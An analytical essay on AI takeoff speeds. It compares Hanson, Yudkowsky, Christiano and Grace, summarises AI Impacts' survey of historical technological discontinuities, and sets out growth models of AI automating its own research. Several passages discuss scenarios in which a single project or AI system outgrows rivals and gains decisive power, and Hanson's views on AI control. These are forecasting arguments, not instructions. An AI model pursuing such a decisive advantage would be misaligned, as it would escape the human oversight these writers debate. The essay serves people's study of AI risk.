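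None of the replacements is quite right. "Smooth" describes the size of the steps, but many people care most about how long the world has between the first AI that can transform it and the first that is far beyond human ability. That period could last only a year in a smooth takeoff if developers scaled up quickly enough. "Long takeoff" and "short takeoff" fit better, but they sound too much like "long timelines" and "short timelines", which refer to when AI arrives. The plainest suggestion was to say "months-long" or "years-long" takeoff. *Takeoff speeds and discontinuities*, a later attempt to map the disagreement, replaces the single word with four questions. Two of these are whether AI would feed its own growth until it reached an extremely high level, and whether there would be a discontinuity around human-level machine intelligence even without self-improvement. In 2018, Christiano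 thought the first was very likely but the second was not.

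## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend?

Grace argued in 2018 that jumps in technology were rare, but she had not finished searching for them. AI Impacts completed its survey two years later and found more jumps than she had expected. She still thought they were fairly uncommon, but gradualists can no longer treat them as almost unheard of.

### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of sudden progress. According to *Discover* magazine's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, they asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched Google for images of abrupt graphs, and offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples. At the end of 2019, they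 still had about fifty suggestions to examine or finish examining.

To turn a suggestion such as "the cotton gin" into a trend, researchers had to choose a measure of progress, for example how much cotton one worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, or the number of injuries. They chose measures that looked likely to contain a jump and had usable data, and skipped measures that nobody cares about.

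Next they estimated how fast each measure had been improving before the suspected jump. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes, they normally assumed either a straight line or steady exponential growth, and took the average rate between an earlier record and the latest one. They then converted the new record into years of progress at that rate. For a straight line, the calculation is:

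jump = (new value − last value) / past gain per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a technology that stalls for a century and then catches up with its old trend all at once has not jumped.

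The researchers recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years large. Many of these jumps were unremarkable, because when data are noisy and sparse, points often fall far from any curve drawn through them. Grace therefore called a jump "robust" only if she judged it a clear break from a well-established trend. The final list depends a good deal on her judgement. She expected that further checking might change the list by one or two events, and would have been surprised by a change of more than three.

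### Ten events

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, spread over 20 of the 38 trends. Of these jumps, 39 were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both. The 14 were spread over 32 percent of the trends and came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes each event.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
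| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude that a man-made object reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 (weapons) |
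| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

The ten events make fourteen jumps because an event counts once for every trend it breaks. The pyramid counts three times because AI Impacts tracked three versions of the height record that were identical at that date. The *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight count twice each. The 32 percent is therefore less informative than it looks, because three of the twelve trends it represents concern tall structures and three concern crossing the Atlantic.

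### Steady gains below a threshold

Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for the fastest crossing, because no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles non-stop. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

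Grace compared this with what would have happened without the range limit. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. Planes then improved faster than ships for sixteen years before one took the Atlantic record, so all of that progress showed up in the record at once.

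The intercontinental missile crossed a similar threshold, and physics determined the size of the jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. On a flat Earth without air, a missile launched at the most efficient angle has an average ground speed of √(gR/2), where g is the acceleration of gravity and R is the range. For 1,600 miles, this is about 6,900 knots, close to Grace's estimate of 7,000. A missile too slow to set a huge speed record would have fallen short of its target. Early missiles cut the time from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

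Grace noted that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and anyone could work out how fast rockets would be when they first had the necessary range. An AI skill with a minimum useful level could behave the same way. An AI system might get steadily better at long projects without replacing anyone, and then replace many people once it could finish a project unaided. People who measured only the jobs it replaced would see a jump, even though the underlying skill had improved steadily.

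### A ship too large to pay

The *Great Eastern*, which the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built to carry passengers to the Far East, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. By many measures, nobody built a larger one for forty years. There was never enough demand to fill its cargo holds, a boiler explosion killed six people on its maiden voyage, and when a rock tore its hull, it was too big for the usual repair docks. After years of losses, the owners sold it, and it later laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

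The *Great Eastern* jumped ahead of its trend because someone was willing to spend far more than the result was worth. Grace suspected something similar of the Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles high so that Germany could frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. The gun had a small payload and poor accuracy. Jumps like these are weak evidence of sudden progress in technology, because people can sometimes reach a record early if they don't care about the price.

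The *Great Eastern*'s 400-year jump also depends heavily on the curve used for the trend. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships, so the researchers used the size of the Royal Navy's biggest warships, whose growth they could treat as exponential. But a hyperbola that rises towards infinity in the late 1860s fits the navy's figures better. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size. All eleven jumps that AI Impacts found in naval tonnage also disappear.

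Measured in years, the jump against the hyperbola could hardly have been larger. A hyperbola reaches infinity on a certain date and passes through every size before then, so no ship can be further ahead of the curve than the time left until that date. Even a ship a thousand times bigger would have been only a decade or so early. Christiano read the history of world output as roughly a hyperbola. If AI follows one too, a system far more powerful than anything before it might be only a few years ahead of its trend, which would not count as a large jump by this method. Counting in years is therefore a poor way to measure jumps in trends that are already rising very fast, though it works well for slow, steady ones.

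### The bomb as a precedent

People often cite nuclear weapons as an example of a sudden technological jump. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives by weight rose from around half that of TNT to around double it, or two doublings. The early nuclear bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which added about eleven more doublings. At the earlier rate, that is some 5,600 years of progress on these rounded numbers. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years, and at more than 3,000 with other plausible curves.

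Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, compared the energy stored in a range of materials and found a gap of more than a thousandfold between the best chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear one. This alone does not guarantee a jump, because the first bombs might have used the energy very inefficiently. Jet-propelled cars, for example, could in principle go much faster than ordinary ones, but the first to beat the speed record beat it only slightly. Grace thought bomb-makers could not start with a feeble bomb, however, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass.

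The first reader to comment disputed that, noting that bombs made from impure plutonium can fizzle and release little energy, and that a later American weapon, the Davy Crockett, had a yield equal to only about 10 tons of TNT. Another reader answered that the Davy Crockett was still comparable to other nuclear weapons in power for its weight, which was the measure at issue. Neither comment showed how hard it would have been to build a weak bomb in 1945.

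A researcher at AI Impacts later argued that physics cannot be the whole explanation. The laser's advantage over other lights was at least as large as the atomic bomb's over chemical explosives, yet the first laser was not very useful. Lasers were cheap to build, so their inventors could start with poor ones. The first uranium bomb used about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so its designers had a strong reason to make it work as a weapon the first time. If this is right, AI is more like the laser, since developers have built and sold many weaker systems.

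Yudkowsky used a different nuclear comparison, a pile of uranium that does almost nothing until it reaches critical mass and then reacts faster than anyone can respond. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warned against conflating the two. Yudkowsky's analogy concerns how one device behaves once it has enough fuel, while the 7,000-year jump concerns how much better the first bombs were than earlier explosives. She thought the behaviour of the pile explained very little of that jump. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, so even if bombs had improved gradually from then until 1945, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. She saw no obvious equivalent in AI of the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects AI to jump because explosives did, but it does not weaken Yudkowsky's argument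 about self-improvement.

Cost estimates support Grace's point from 2018 that the atomic bomb was not clearly cost-effective. AI Impacts estimated that an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT-equivalent to manufacture, in 2014 dollars, or about $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is spread over the first nine bombs. TNT cost roughly $10,500 a ton, though the comparison is rough because this figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, AI Impacts suggested that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements there and usually find plenty of small ones.

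Christiano reached a similar conclusion about cost in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. He estimated that America's wartime atomic bombs killed people at about the same cost as firebombing, even with development included, and that by 1950 they were about ten times cheaper. But he also thought a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, while in any other technology the lead would have to be much longer. He considered the case for a jump far stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, because physics offers only a few kinds of energy and there is hardly any way to make a nuclear bomb worse except by making it more expensive. He therefore argued that gradualism made no strong prediction about the bomb, and that the bomb should count little against it.

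One reader who replied to Christiano argued that cost per ton misses what changed, since destroying a city had once taken a long campaign and now took a single mission, and suggested measuring the time needed per target destroyed. Others doubted that America could have used its lead. It had the only nuclear weapons for just over four years, but in 1948 it still had fewer than a hundred, and it would have had to deliver them in bombers that new jet fighters could catch. Another reader thought this slow build-up made the bomb a poor guide to AI, because factories need years to build many bombs, while anyone with enough computers can copy software at once.

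The time needed to destroy a target is the better measure for Grace's original question, whether a small group could take over the world, because a bomb that costs as much per ton as TNT can still decide a war. The difference between bombs and software also makes a short lead in AI more dangerous than the same lead in bombs. The precedent is weak evidence that AGI will arrive suddenly, but it shows that military power can change suddenly while value for money improves smoothly.

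### Two measures of AI

AI Impacts included two trends from AI and found no jump of more than ten years in either. One was the error rate in ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling pictures, which the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent of the images, while every other entrant from 2010 to 2012 mislabelled at least 25 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend if the error rate was falling in a straight line, and four or six years ahead on two other plausible scales.

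The fact that AlexNet counted as gradual is weaker evidence for smooth progress than it sounds. The ImageNet contest was only two years old, so the researchers had almost no trend to compare with. AlexNet cut the error rate by about 9 percentage points, which was about four years of progress in one year on a straight-line trend. A ten-year jump would have needed eleven years of progress in one, or a cut of about 25 points, which AlexNet could have achieved only by labeling nearly every image correctly.

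Chess is a better test because its record is much longer. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018, and the largest notable jump is four years, in 2008. In the 2021 interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace told Daniel Filan that chess programs were at roughly amateur level almost from the start and took something like fifty years to become superhuman. She had looked at other narrow skills only briefly, but thought it was at least quite common for programs to take decades to cross the human range. Two trends are very few, as she acknowledged, and chess players had long had an exact way to measure progress.

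### From past technologies to AGI

AI Impacts looked for technologies that people already thought had jumped, so the researchers treated their 32 percent as a loose upper limit on how often an ordinary trend contains a large, robust jump. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 percent of the 50 technologies. If about a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, 4 in 50 would remain, and he settled on a chance of about 10 percent for a typical technology.

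Sempere's sample is fairer, but he judged jumps more loosely. A researcher from AI Impacts noticed that eight of his technologies were also in the survey. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps, while AI Impacts had confirmed only three, though all three were large and robust. Sempere thought the survey's strict standard also excluded real jumps for lack of good data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. He raised his estimate for AI to about 30 percent, partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a jump, but admitted he had no principled way of making this adjustment.

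These percentages give the chance that a jump occurs somewhere in a technology's history, which is not quite what a forecaster of AGI needs to know. Grace also reported that the average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any given year. That figure is low because it averages over long periods in which little happened. She also calculated that such jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all progress in the average trend. If AGI is a particular level of ability that AI will eventually reach, the 14 percent is the more relevant figure, because it estimates the chance that any given level arrives in a jump. It is an upper limit, since it comes from the same hand-picked trends.

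All these estimates concern jumps of at least a century, but a much smaller jump could matter in AI. Christiano thought in 2018 that the impact of AI doubled about every year. At that pace, a ten-year jump would make AI a thousand times more impactful at once, and a four-year jump would make it sixteen times more impactful. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, one participant imagined a secret American project that spent about $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. The participant calculated that this project would be less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power for AI. That is too small to count as even a moderate jump in the survey, though the project would have spent ten thousand times as much as its rivals.

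The method also leaves out the first appearance of an ability, because AI Impacts counted a record as a jump only if there were at least two earlier records to compare it with. Some people who expect a jump believe that AGI depends on one missing insight. If they are right, the crucial ability may have no earlier record, and we cannot learn how often that happens from a survey of established trends.

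AI Impacts found far more jumps in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to what people want the product to do. Sixteen product features accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. Six measures of product performance had two jumps, neither of them large. Three measures of overall value, including cost, had none, although Grace warned that these were hard to measure and that jumps in them might be hidden. This supports Christiano's expectation that progress will be smoother in economic value than in particular abilities.

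Sudden changes in the speed of progress were common too. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one of those changes came with a jump. She checked this only quickly, but the pattern suggests that a jump is often the first sign of a faster trend. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The land speed record sped up even more, from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour a year, at about the time jet-propelled cars arrived. Yet the land speed record never jumped more than ten years ahead of a single straight line through all the earlier records.

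## What did the later writers take from Hanson, and what did they reject?

Hanson and the writers of 2018 all believed that technology mostly improves through many small gains, and the AI Impacts survey gives that belief fair support, at least for the things customers pay for. The later writers disagreed with Hanson about what kind of machine would arrive and whether anyone should prepare for it. The table below compares Hanson's 2008 position with that of Christiano and Grace in 2018.

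| Question | Hanson in 2008 | Christiano and Grace in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | Thousands of small insights, mostly from people who make and use the tools | Many small improvements, with heavy spending by developers who see AGI coming |
| Size of the steps | Small in the technology, but with a sharp break in economic growth | Small in the technology; Christiano also expected growth to pass through intermediate rates |
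| Local or global | Many firms share the gains | Rivals stay close behind the leader; Grace thought a small group's takeover less likely without a jump |
| Route to machine intelligence | Emulation of human brains | Software that developers improve for usefulness |
| Arrival date | Emulation between 2028 and 2068 | Not part of the argument; Christiano used 2050 as an illustration |
| Length of the transition | About three years to annual doubling, then faster | Christiano: some years between 50 and 100 percent annual growth |
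| Self-improvement | One feedback loop among dozens | Christiano: very likely to end in an intelligence explosion; Grace: wanted a positive reason to expect one |
| Urgency of safety work | Worth some thought by a few people | A live research problem for Christiano, even without a jump |

The later gradualists kept Hanson's smooth progress but dropped his reasons for expecting a long wait before the transition. People often say they dropped his long time scales, but his transition was never long. In his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander described Hanson as expecting inventors to change the world over decades or centuries, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. Hanson did use the Industrial Revolution as his model, but scaled it down to a few years. If anything, Christiano's transition is longer.

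### Rivals that speed up together

Hanson made his fullest case against a lone winner in 2014, in "I Still Don't Get Foom," a post he wrote after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The post appears in *Our Future*, a collection of his blog writing on Arjun Panickssery's website. Bostrom had drawn a curve for a single project whose system starts out less capable than one human and soon exceeds all of humanity. Hanson asked how the project could innovate so much faster than everyone else when they were already trying as hard as they could.

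Hanson doubted that self-improvement would let one project pull far ahead of the others. He argued that better software may well help people write better software, but if it helps other projects nearly as much, the leader gains little on them. A project that works in secret stops rivals from copying its ideas, but it also gives up revenue it could have used to grow. He compared imagining that one project will invent superintelligence to hearing in the year 1000 that "industry" is coming and picturing a blacksmith who forges one and waves it about in the town square.

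This argument compares a project with its rivals, so it is consistent with all of them speeding up together, as Christiano forecast. He accepted a feedback loop strong enough to end in an intelligence explosion, and expected a whole industry to be part of it. This departs from Hanson more than it first appears to, because Hanson had argued in 2008 that ordinary economies are full of feedback loops and still grow at steady rates. But Hanson had aimed his strongest arguments at the lone project, and Christiano could use those without accepting the rest.

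Both versions depend on the words "nearly as much". Hanson assumed that a team with an improvement usually sells access to it. If a company instead kept its best system for its own research and sold a weaker one, the loop would run faster inside the company than outside, and it could get far ahead of its competitors without any single large discovery.

### Debts and resemblances

Alexander wrote that the "gradualist torch" had passed from Hanson to Christiano, whose essay revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones. Christiano began the essay by crediting the question to futurists in general, who had "argued for years" about whether AGI would look more like a breakthrough within a small group or a continuous, widely distributed acceleration. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated much the same question. But Christiano's four-year test leaves out who produces the growth.

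Christiano's and Hanson's confidence is hard to compare because they were answering different questions. Christiano told Alexander that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, whereas Hanson had put Yudkowsky's scenario below 1 percent. But Christiano's estimate covers any takeoff that fails the four-year test, probably including the one Hanson himself forecast in 2008, so the gap between the two numbers does not by itself show that Christiano was a much less committed gradualist.

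Hanson cited work that Grace published in 2013 to support his claim that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware. This is one of fifteen reasons to doubt a local explosion that he gives in his book on brain emulation, in a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson and Christiano both relied on Brad DeLong's estimates of past world output, so their agreement that growth has sped up enormously is not independent confirmation.

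Other similarities may not be borrowings from Hanson. His list includes the argument that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, so a modest difference in brains could have had an enormous effect. Grace made a similar point in 2018. Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee comparison was that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. This is the better defence of gradualism, because Hanson's argument leaves a threshold in place. Hanson himself thought that culture plausibly had one, and someone who expects a sudden jump can ask whether AI systems will cross a similar threshold when they begin to learn from one another.

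Muehlhauser called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea of a local intelligence explosion, but he agreed with a reader who complained that the studies Hanson cited made a much weaker case than Hanson's unqualified assertions suggested. Hanson's fifteen reasons are best read as a list of his judgements, several of which rest on his years in AI research.

### Giving up emulation, and the long wait

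The most visible change was that later writers doubted brain emulation would come before AI. Alexander remarked that machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading, which made Hanson's scenario look less likely and his position less relevant. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, had already made a similar objection in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He thought Hanson was probably right that there would be no foom, but found it very shaky to expect brain emulation within a century and not AI. Hall predicted that once AI started to work, money and talent would pour in, as they did into aviation once people believed the Wright brothers, and that the resulting progress would attract still more money.

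Dropping emulation strengthened the case for continuous progress. Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version comes first, and is nearly as valuable, works poorly for emulation. Hanson admitted in his 2014 post that he could at least see a plausible story of sudden gain from emulation, because an emulation that almost works is not very useful. Software that almost matches a person, though, can do plenty of paid work.

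Hanson's forecast of a long wait also depended on the route to AI, because he expected emulation within decades but thought ordinary software would need far longer. He wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and in 2017 that AI without emulation was several centuries away. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that the AI boom of the time did not seem different from earlier ones, and that progress was unlikely to be lumpy enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning.

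His estimate depends on how much work remains, and his position on that was shaky. In "A.I. Old-Timers", a May 2008 post, he described veteran researchers' view, which he broadly shared, that people had a rough sense of how many small innovations human-level AI would need and how quickly they accumulate. By 2019 he was telling AI Impacts that nobody had a good sense of how much research was left. Without that number, progress in small steps could take a short time or a long one.

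Neither Christiano nor Grace gave a date in their 2018 essays to replace Hanson's estimate of centuries. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, machine-learning researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. This is sometimes taken for Grace's own forecast, but it was the researchers' opinion and not necessarily hers. Christiano's belief that AI's impact was doubling about every year is more informative. If AI had added a thousandth of world output in 2018, ten doublings would bring its contribution to about the size of the whole 2018 economy. He did not offer this calculation as a forecast, and a doubling rate can fall. But anyone who thought impact was doubling even every few years had little reason to expect a wait of centuries.

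### Stairs or a ramp

Hanson and Christiano both used the distant past to show that growth could speed up again. Hanson divided history into eras of steady growth, with a jump in the growth rate between them, while Christiano described it with a hyperbola, in which the growth rate rises continuously.

The staircase and the ramp have almost the same average slope. In Hanson's preferred version of the model, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting era, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times in the move to farming. Output doubled another 7.6 times under farming, and the growth rate then doubled 7.2 times in the move to industry. Overall, the growth rate doubled about 0.9 times for each doubling of output. The figures Christiano listed, up to 1975, also give about 0.9. Because the two shapes start and finish at nearly the same places, choosing between them requires knowing how growth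 behaved within each era.

Hanson's curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbola did, but it had eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. Each of its three exponential eras needs a starting level and a growth rate, and two more numbers set how abrupt the transitions are. Hanson also tried adding separate eras together without adjustable transitions. To match the data, he then needed an extra era between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, and he could find no natural interpretation for it. Growth evidently rose gradually in those centuries, which fits the ramp.

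In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population, and the curve reached infinity early in the twenty-first century. The result was an early warning against hyperbolas. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, revisited the idea in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, growth sped up as the economy got larger, but he added random shocks so that a plague or a slow century could be treated as bad luck. Fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 B.C., the model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Roodman did not take the infinity literally, but he thought it showed that long-run growth is unstable and that people should take the possibility of explosive growth seriously.

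Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, replied the same year in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the ancient figures are too unreliable to favor a smooth hyperbola over a few separate accelerations. Most of them are rough guesses. Hanson's paper contains some of the evidence for this. DeLong inferred output before 10,000 B.C. from population figures that came from speculations in a single source, then forty years old. Hanson discarded those figures.

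Small errors matter here because growth was so slow. Suppose output under farming really doubled every 900 years, growing about 2.2-fold in a millennium. If the starting and ending estimates could each be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a historian might find anything from a slight fall to nearly a fivefold rise. Hanson found that the main errors in his own fit came from swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Garfinkel's objection therefore weakens both Hanson's claim to have found exact eras and Christiano's claim to have found a smooth curve, but it does little to weaken the observation that the economy grows vastly faster now than it did ten thousand years ago.

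Whether past growth accelerated continuously or in steps affects what people should expect to see before AI transforms the economy. If it accelerated continuously, the steady growth of recent decades is an anomaly. The usual explanation is that extra output once supported more people, who had more ideas, until richer families stopped having more children. AI could restore the link between output and ideas, since firms can spend extra revenue on more machine workers. If growth accelerated in steps, as Hanson argued, steady growth is normal and will continue until something new arrives.

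In his 2013 post "A History Of Foom", Hanson suggested that each past acceleration came from a better way to share innovations. Culture let people copy behaviour. Long-distance trade carried improved seeds and animals, and networks of specialists later spread techniques through journals and meetings. He thought emulation might make mental skills easier to share, because people could copy whole minds instead of teaching each other. Any trained AI system can also be copied whole, so this part of his theory still applies without emulation.

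His growth paper also suggests that the next era's way of growing should first appear in a small sector that already grows at the pace the whole economy will later reach. For instance, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. Hanson offered this only as a weak hint, but if it is right, total output gives little early warning, because a sector that doubles every year can be too small to affect world growth until a few years before it dominates.

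### Hanson on risk without a leap

In 2008 Hanson wrote that someone should think about the danger of a self-improving AI, but that too many people treated it as the default future. By August 2017 the subject had become, in his words, something of an industry. In "Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now", he argued that a local explosion was still the main reason for society to worry. He reasoned that firms and nations are already more powerful than any individual, yet in most important ways people control them through law, competition, social norms and politics. These methods would fail only if one system could outgrow everyone else combined. The other motive he saw was to keep all future generations under the control of the present one, which he thought very hard to achieve and not obviously worth it.

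Some readers complained privately that Hanson had ignored people who worried about AI without expecting foom. He answered in October 2017 with "An Outside View of AI Control". He considered a scenario in which software does almost all jobs, nobody emulates brains, and no project leaps ahead. Christiano expected a similar future, so the post is a good guide to what Hanson thought of the revised view.

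Hanson found this prospect fairly reassuring. Most software would do narrow tasks, and the main dangers with a narrow tool are that it works badly or that an enemy seizes it. AI researchers worry about a system that is very effective at pursuing the wrong goal, but that danger would be concentrated in broad jobs such as investment, management, law and government. Even there, he argued, the losses would mostly fall on the people who had relied on the system. Investors might lose their money, for example, or citizens might live under a worse police force. Waste and parasites would increase as wealth grew, but people would still get more of what they wanted than before.

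Hanson therefore advised people to save money for later work on AI control, or to improve general institutions. He compared early research on AI to trying to work out in the year 1000 how to govern complex firms. Christiano, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, clearly disagreed, since he believed that humans could lose control of AI gradually as well as suddenly.

Hanson concedes a point that counts against his own conclusion. He expected wars and revolutions to come faster as economic growth sped up, so people who did not speed up with it would face greater risks unless they found faster allies to protect them. He also thought an AI economy might double every month. By his count, world output has doubled about 26 times in human history, and at one doubling a month, an ordinary person would live through as many in just over two years. If upheavals keep pace with doublings, as he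 supposed, "mostly local" losses could add up very quickly.

In "How Lumpy AI Services?" (2019), Hanson considered another way that power might concentrate. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI would consist of many narrow services from separate suppliers instead of one all-purpose agent. Critics replied that a unified system would be more efficient. The AI researcher Rohin Shah expected the separate services to come first, because they need less computing, but thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build it. Hanson compared the critics' view to the Marxist prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Economists know many reasons why firms buy from one another instead of doing everything themselves, and he thought similar reasons would keep AI systems from merging. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't answer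 Shah, who was drawing on the experience that machine-learning systems trained for a whole task tend to beat systems assembled from parts.

Hanson kept his view after language models appeared. In "Foom Update", from May 2022, he noted that they did practically nothing to improve themselves and that the best was not much better than the second or third best. He considered this weak evidence against a single winner, and thought advanced general AI was still a long way off. But his point about self-improvement describes the systems of 2022, and no longer applies once AI does a substantial share of AI research.

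Hanson restated his forecast in March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, in the Overcoming Bias post *AI Risk, Again*. He wrote that some time in the next few centuries the world economy would probably enter a transition lasting roughly a decade, and then double every few months or faster. He thought AI was the most likely cause, perhaps as brain emulations or perhaps in some more alien form. Growth might then accelerate again within a year or two.

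That transition is longer than the one he described in 2008, and the growth after it is slower. If "a few months" means three, and the growth rate rises by the same percentage each year for a decade, output triples in the four years before its first annual doubling, which easily passes Christiano's test. If growth is hyperbolic instead, output grows about 1.9-fold in those four years and narrowly fails. Hanson had moved closer to Christiano's slow takeoff, though he still expected the transition much later than Christiano did.

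Hanson saw the decade as a reason for calm because he thought it would give ordinary software testing plenty of time to reveal a system with the wrong goals. Leaders of firms and governments already divert some of what they control to themselves, and he argued that even if AI managers took two or four times as much, people would still be better off in a rich and growing economy. He was more afraid that regulation would halt progress, as he believed it had with nuclear power.

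In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson advised working harder on controls once people could see "concrete serious control problems". He did not think the chatbots of early 2023 qualified, because they were not self-improving agents with hidden intentions. He and Christiano therefore disagree about urgency partly because they disagree about when such systems will arrive. Someone who accepted Hanson's rule but expected them within a decade instead of within centuries would have to begin the work much sooner than he advised.

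## How can progress be continuous and still take only a few years?

Hanson's advice to wait assumed a transition of about a decade. The transition could be much shorter without a sudden jump if AI did a growing share of AI research, so that each improvement sped up the next. Economists and AI researchers have since built several of the quantitative models that Grace wanted to see, and most share a small mathematical core.

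### Two exponents

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of computers can do, and let E be research effort. A common assumption in growth economics is:

growth rate of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

The constant k sets the starting pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6, because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly the easy improvements run out. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows further growth by 29 percent unless effort rises to compensate.

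While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does the research, better software also adds researchers, because computers that could run a million AI researchers can run two million after efficiency doubles. E then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. The four-year test described earlier comes from the same equation, with world output in place of software and b in place of λ − β.

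Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and β is 0.5.

| λ | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Gain after one year | Gain after five years | Formal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7 percent longer | 3.8-fold | about 220-fold | none |
| 0.5 | 1 | the same | 4-fold | about 1,000-fold | none |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7 percent shorter | 4.2-fold | about 65,000-fold | after 7.5 years |
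| 1 | 2 | 29 percent shorter | 5.8-fold | past the limit | after 1.7 years |

The formal limit is the sum of the ever-shorter doubling times, as in the earlier model of world output. For the last row, that is 0.5 / (1 − 0.71), or about 1.7 years.

All four curves are smooth and none contains a breakthrough, but they can still look abrupt to outsiders. If a laboratory in the last row released a system every six months, the first would be twice as efficient as the starting point, the second three times as efficient as the first, and the third twelve times as efficient as the second. People inside the laboratory would have seen steady gains every week.

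It would also be hard to tell in the early months which row describes the real world. After a year, the gains range only from 3.8-fold to 5.8-fold, a difference that the usual errors in measuring software progress could hide. And a loop that is slowing down can still produce a 220-fold gain in five years.

The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but the length of the takeoff also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If it took one month instead of six, the takeoff in the third row would last 15 months instead of 7.5 years.

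### Davidson's three years

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the whole process in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the mental tasks people do, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" meant that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could adapt their work within a year if they made it a priority. He chose 20 percent because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might account for 5 percent, and by 50 percent the transformation might be well under way. AI at his starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

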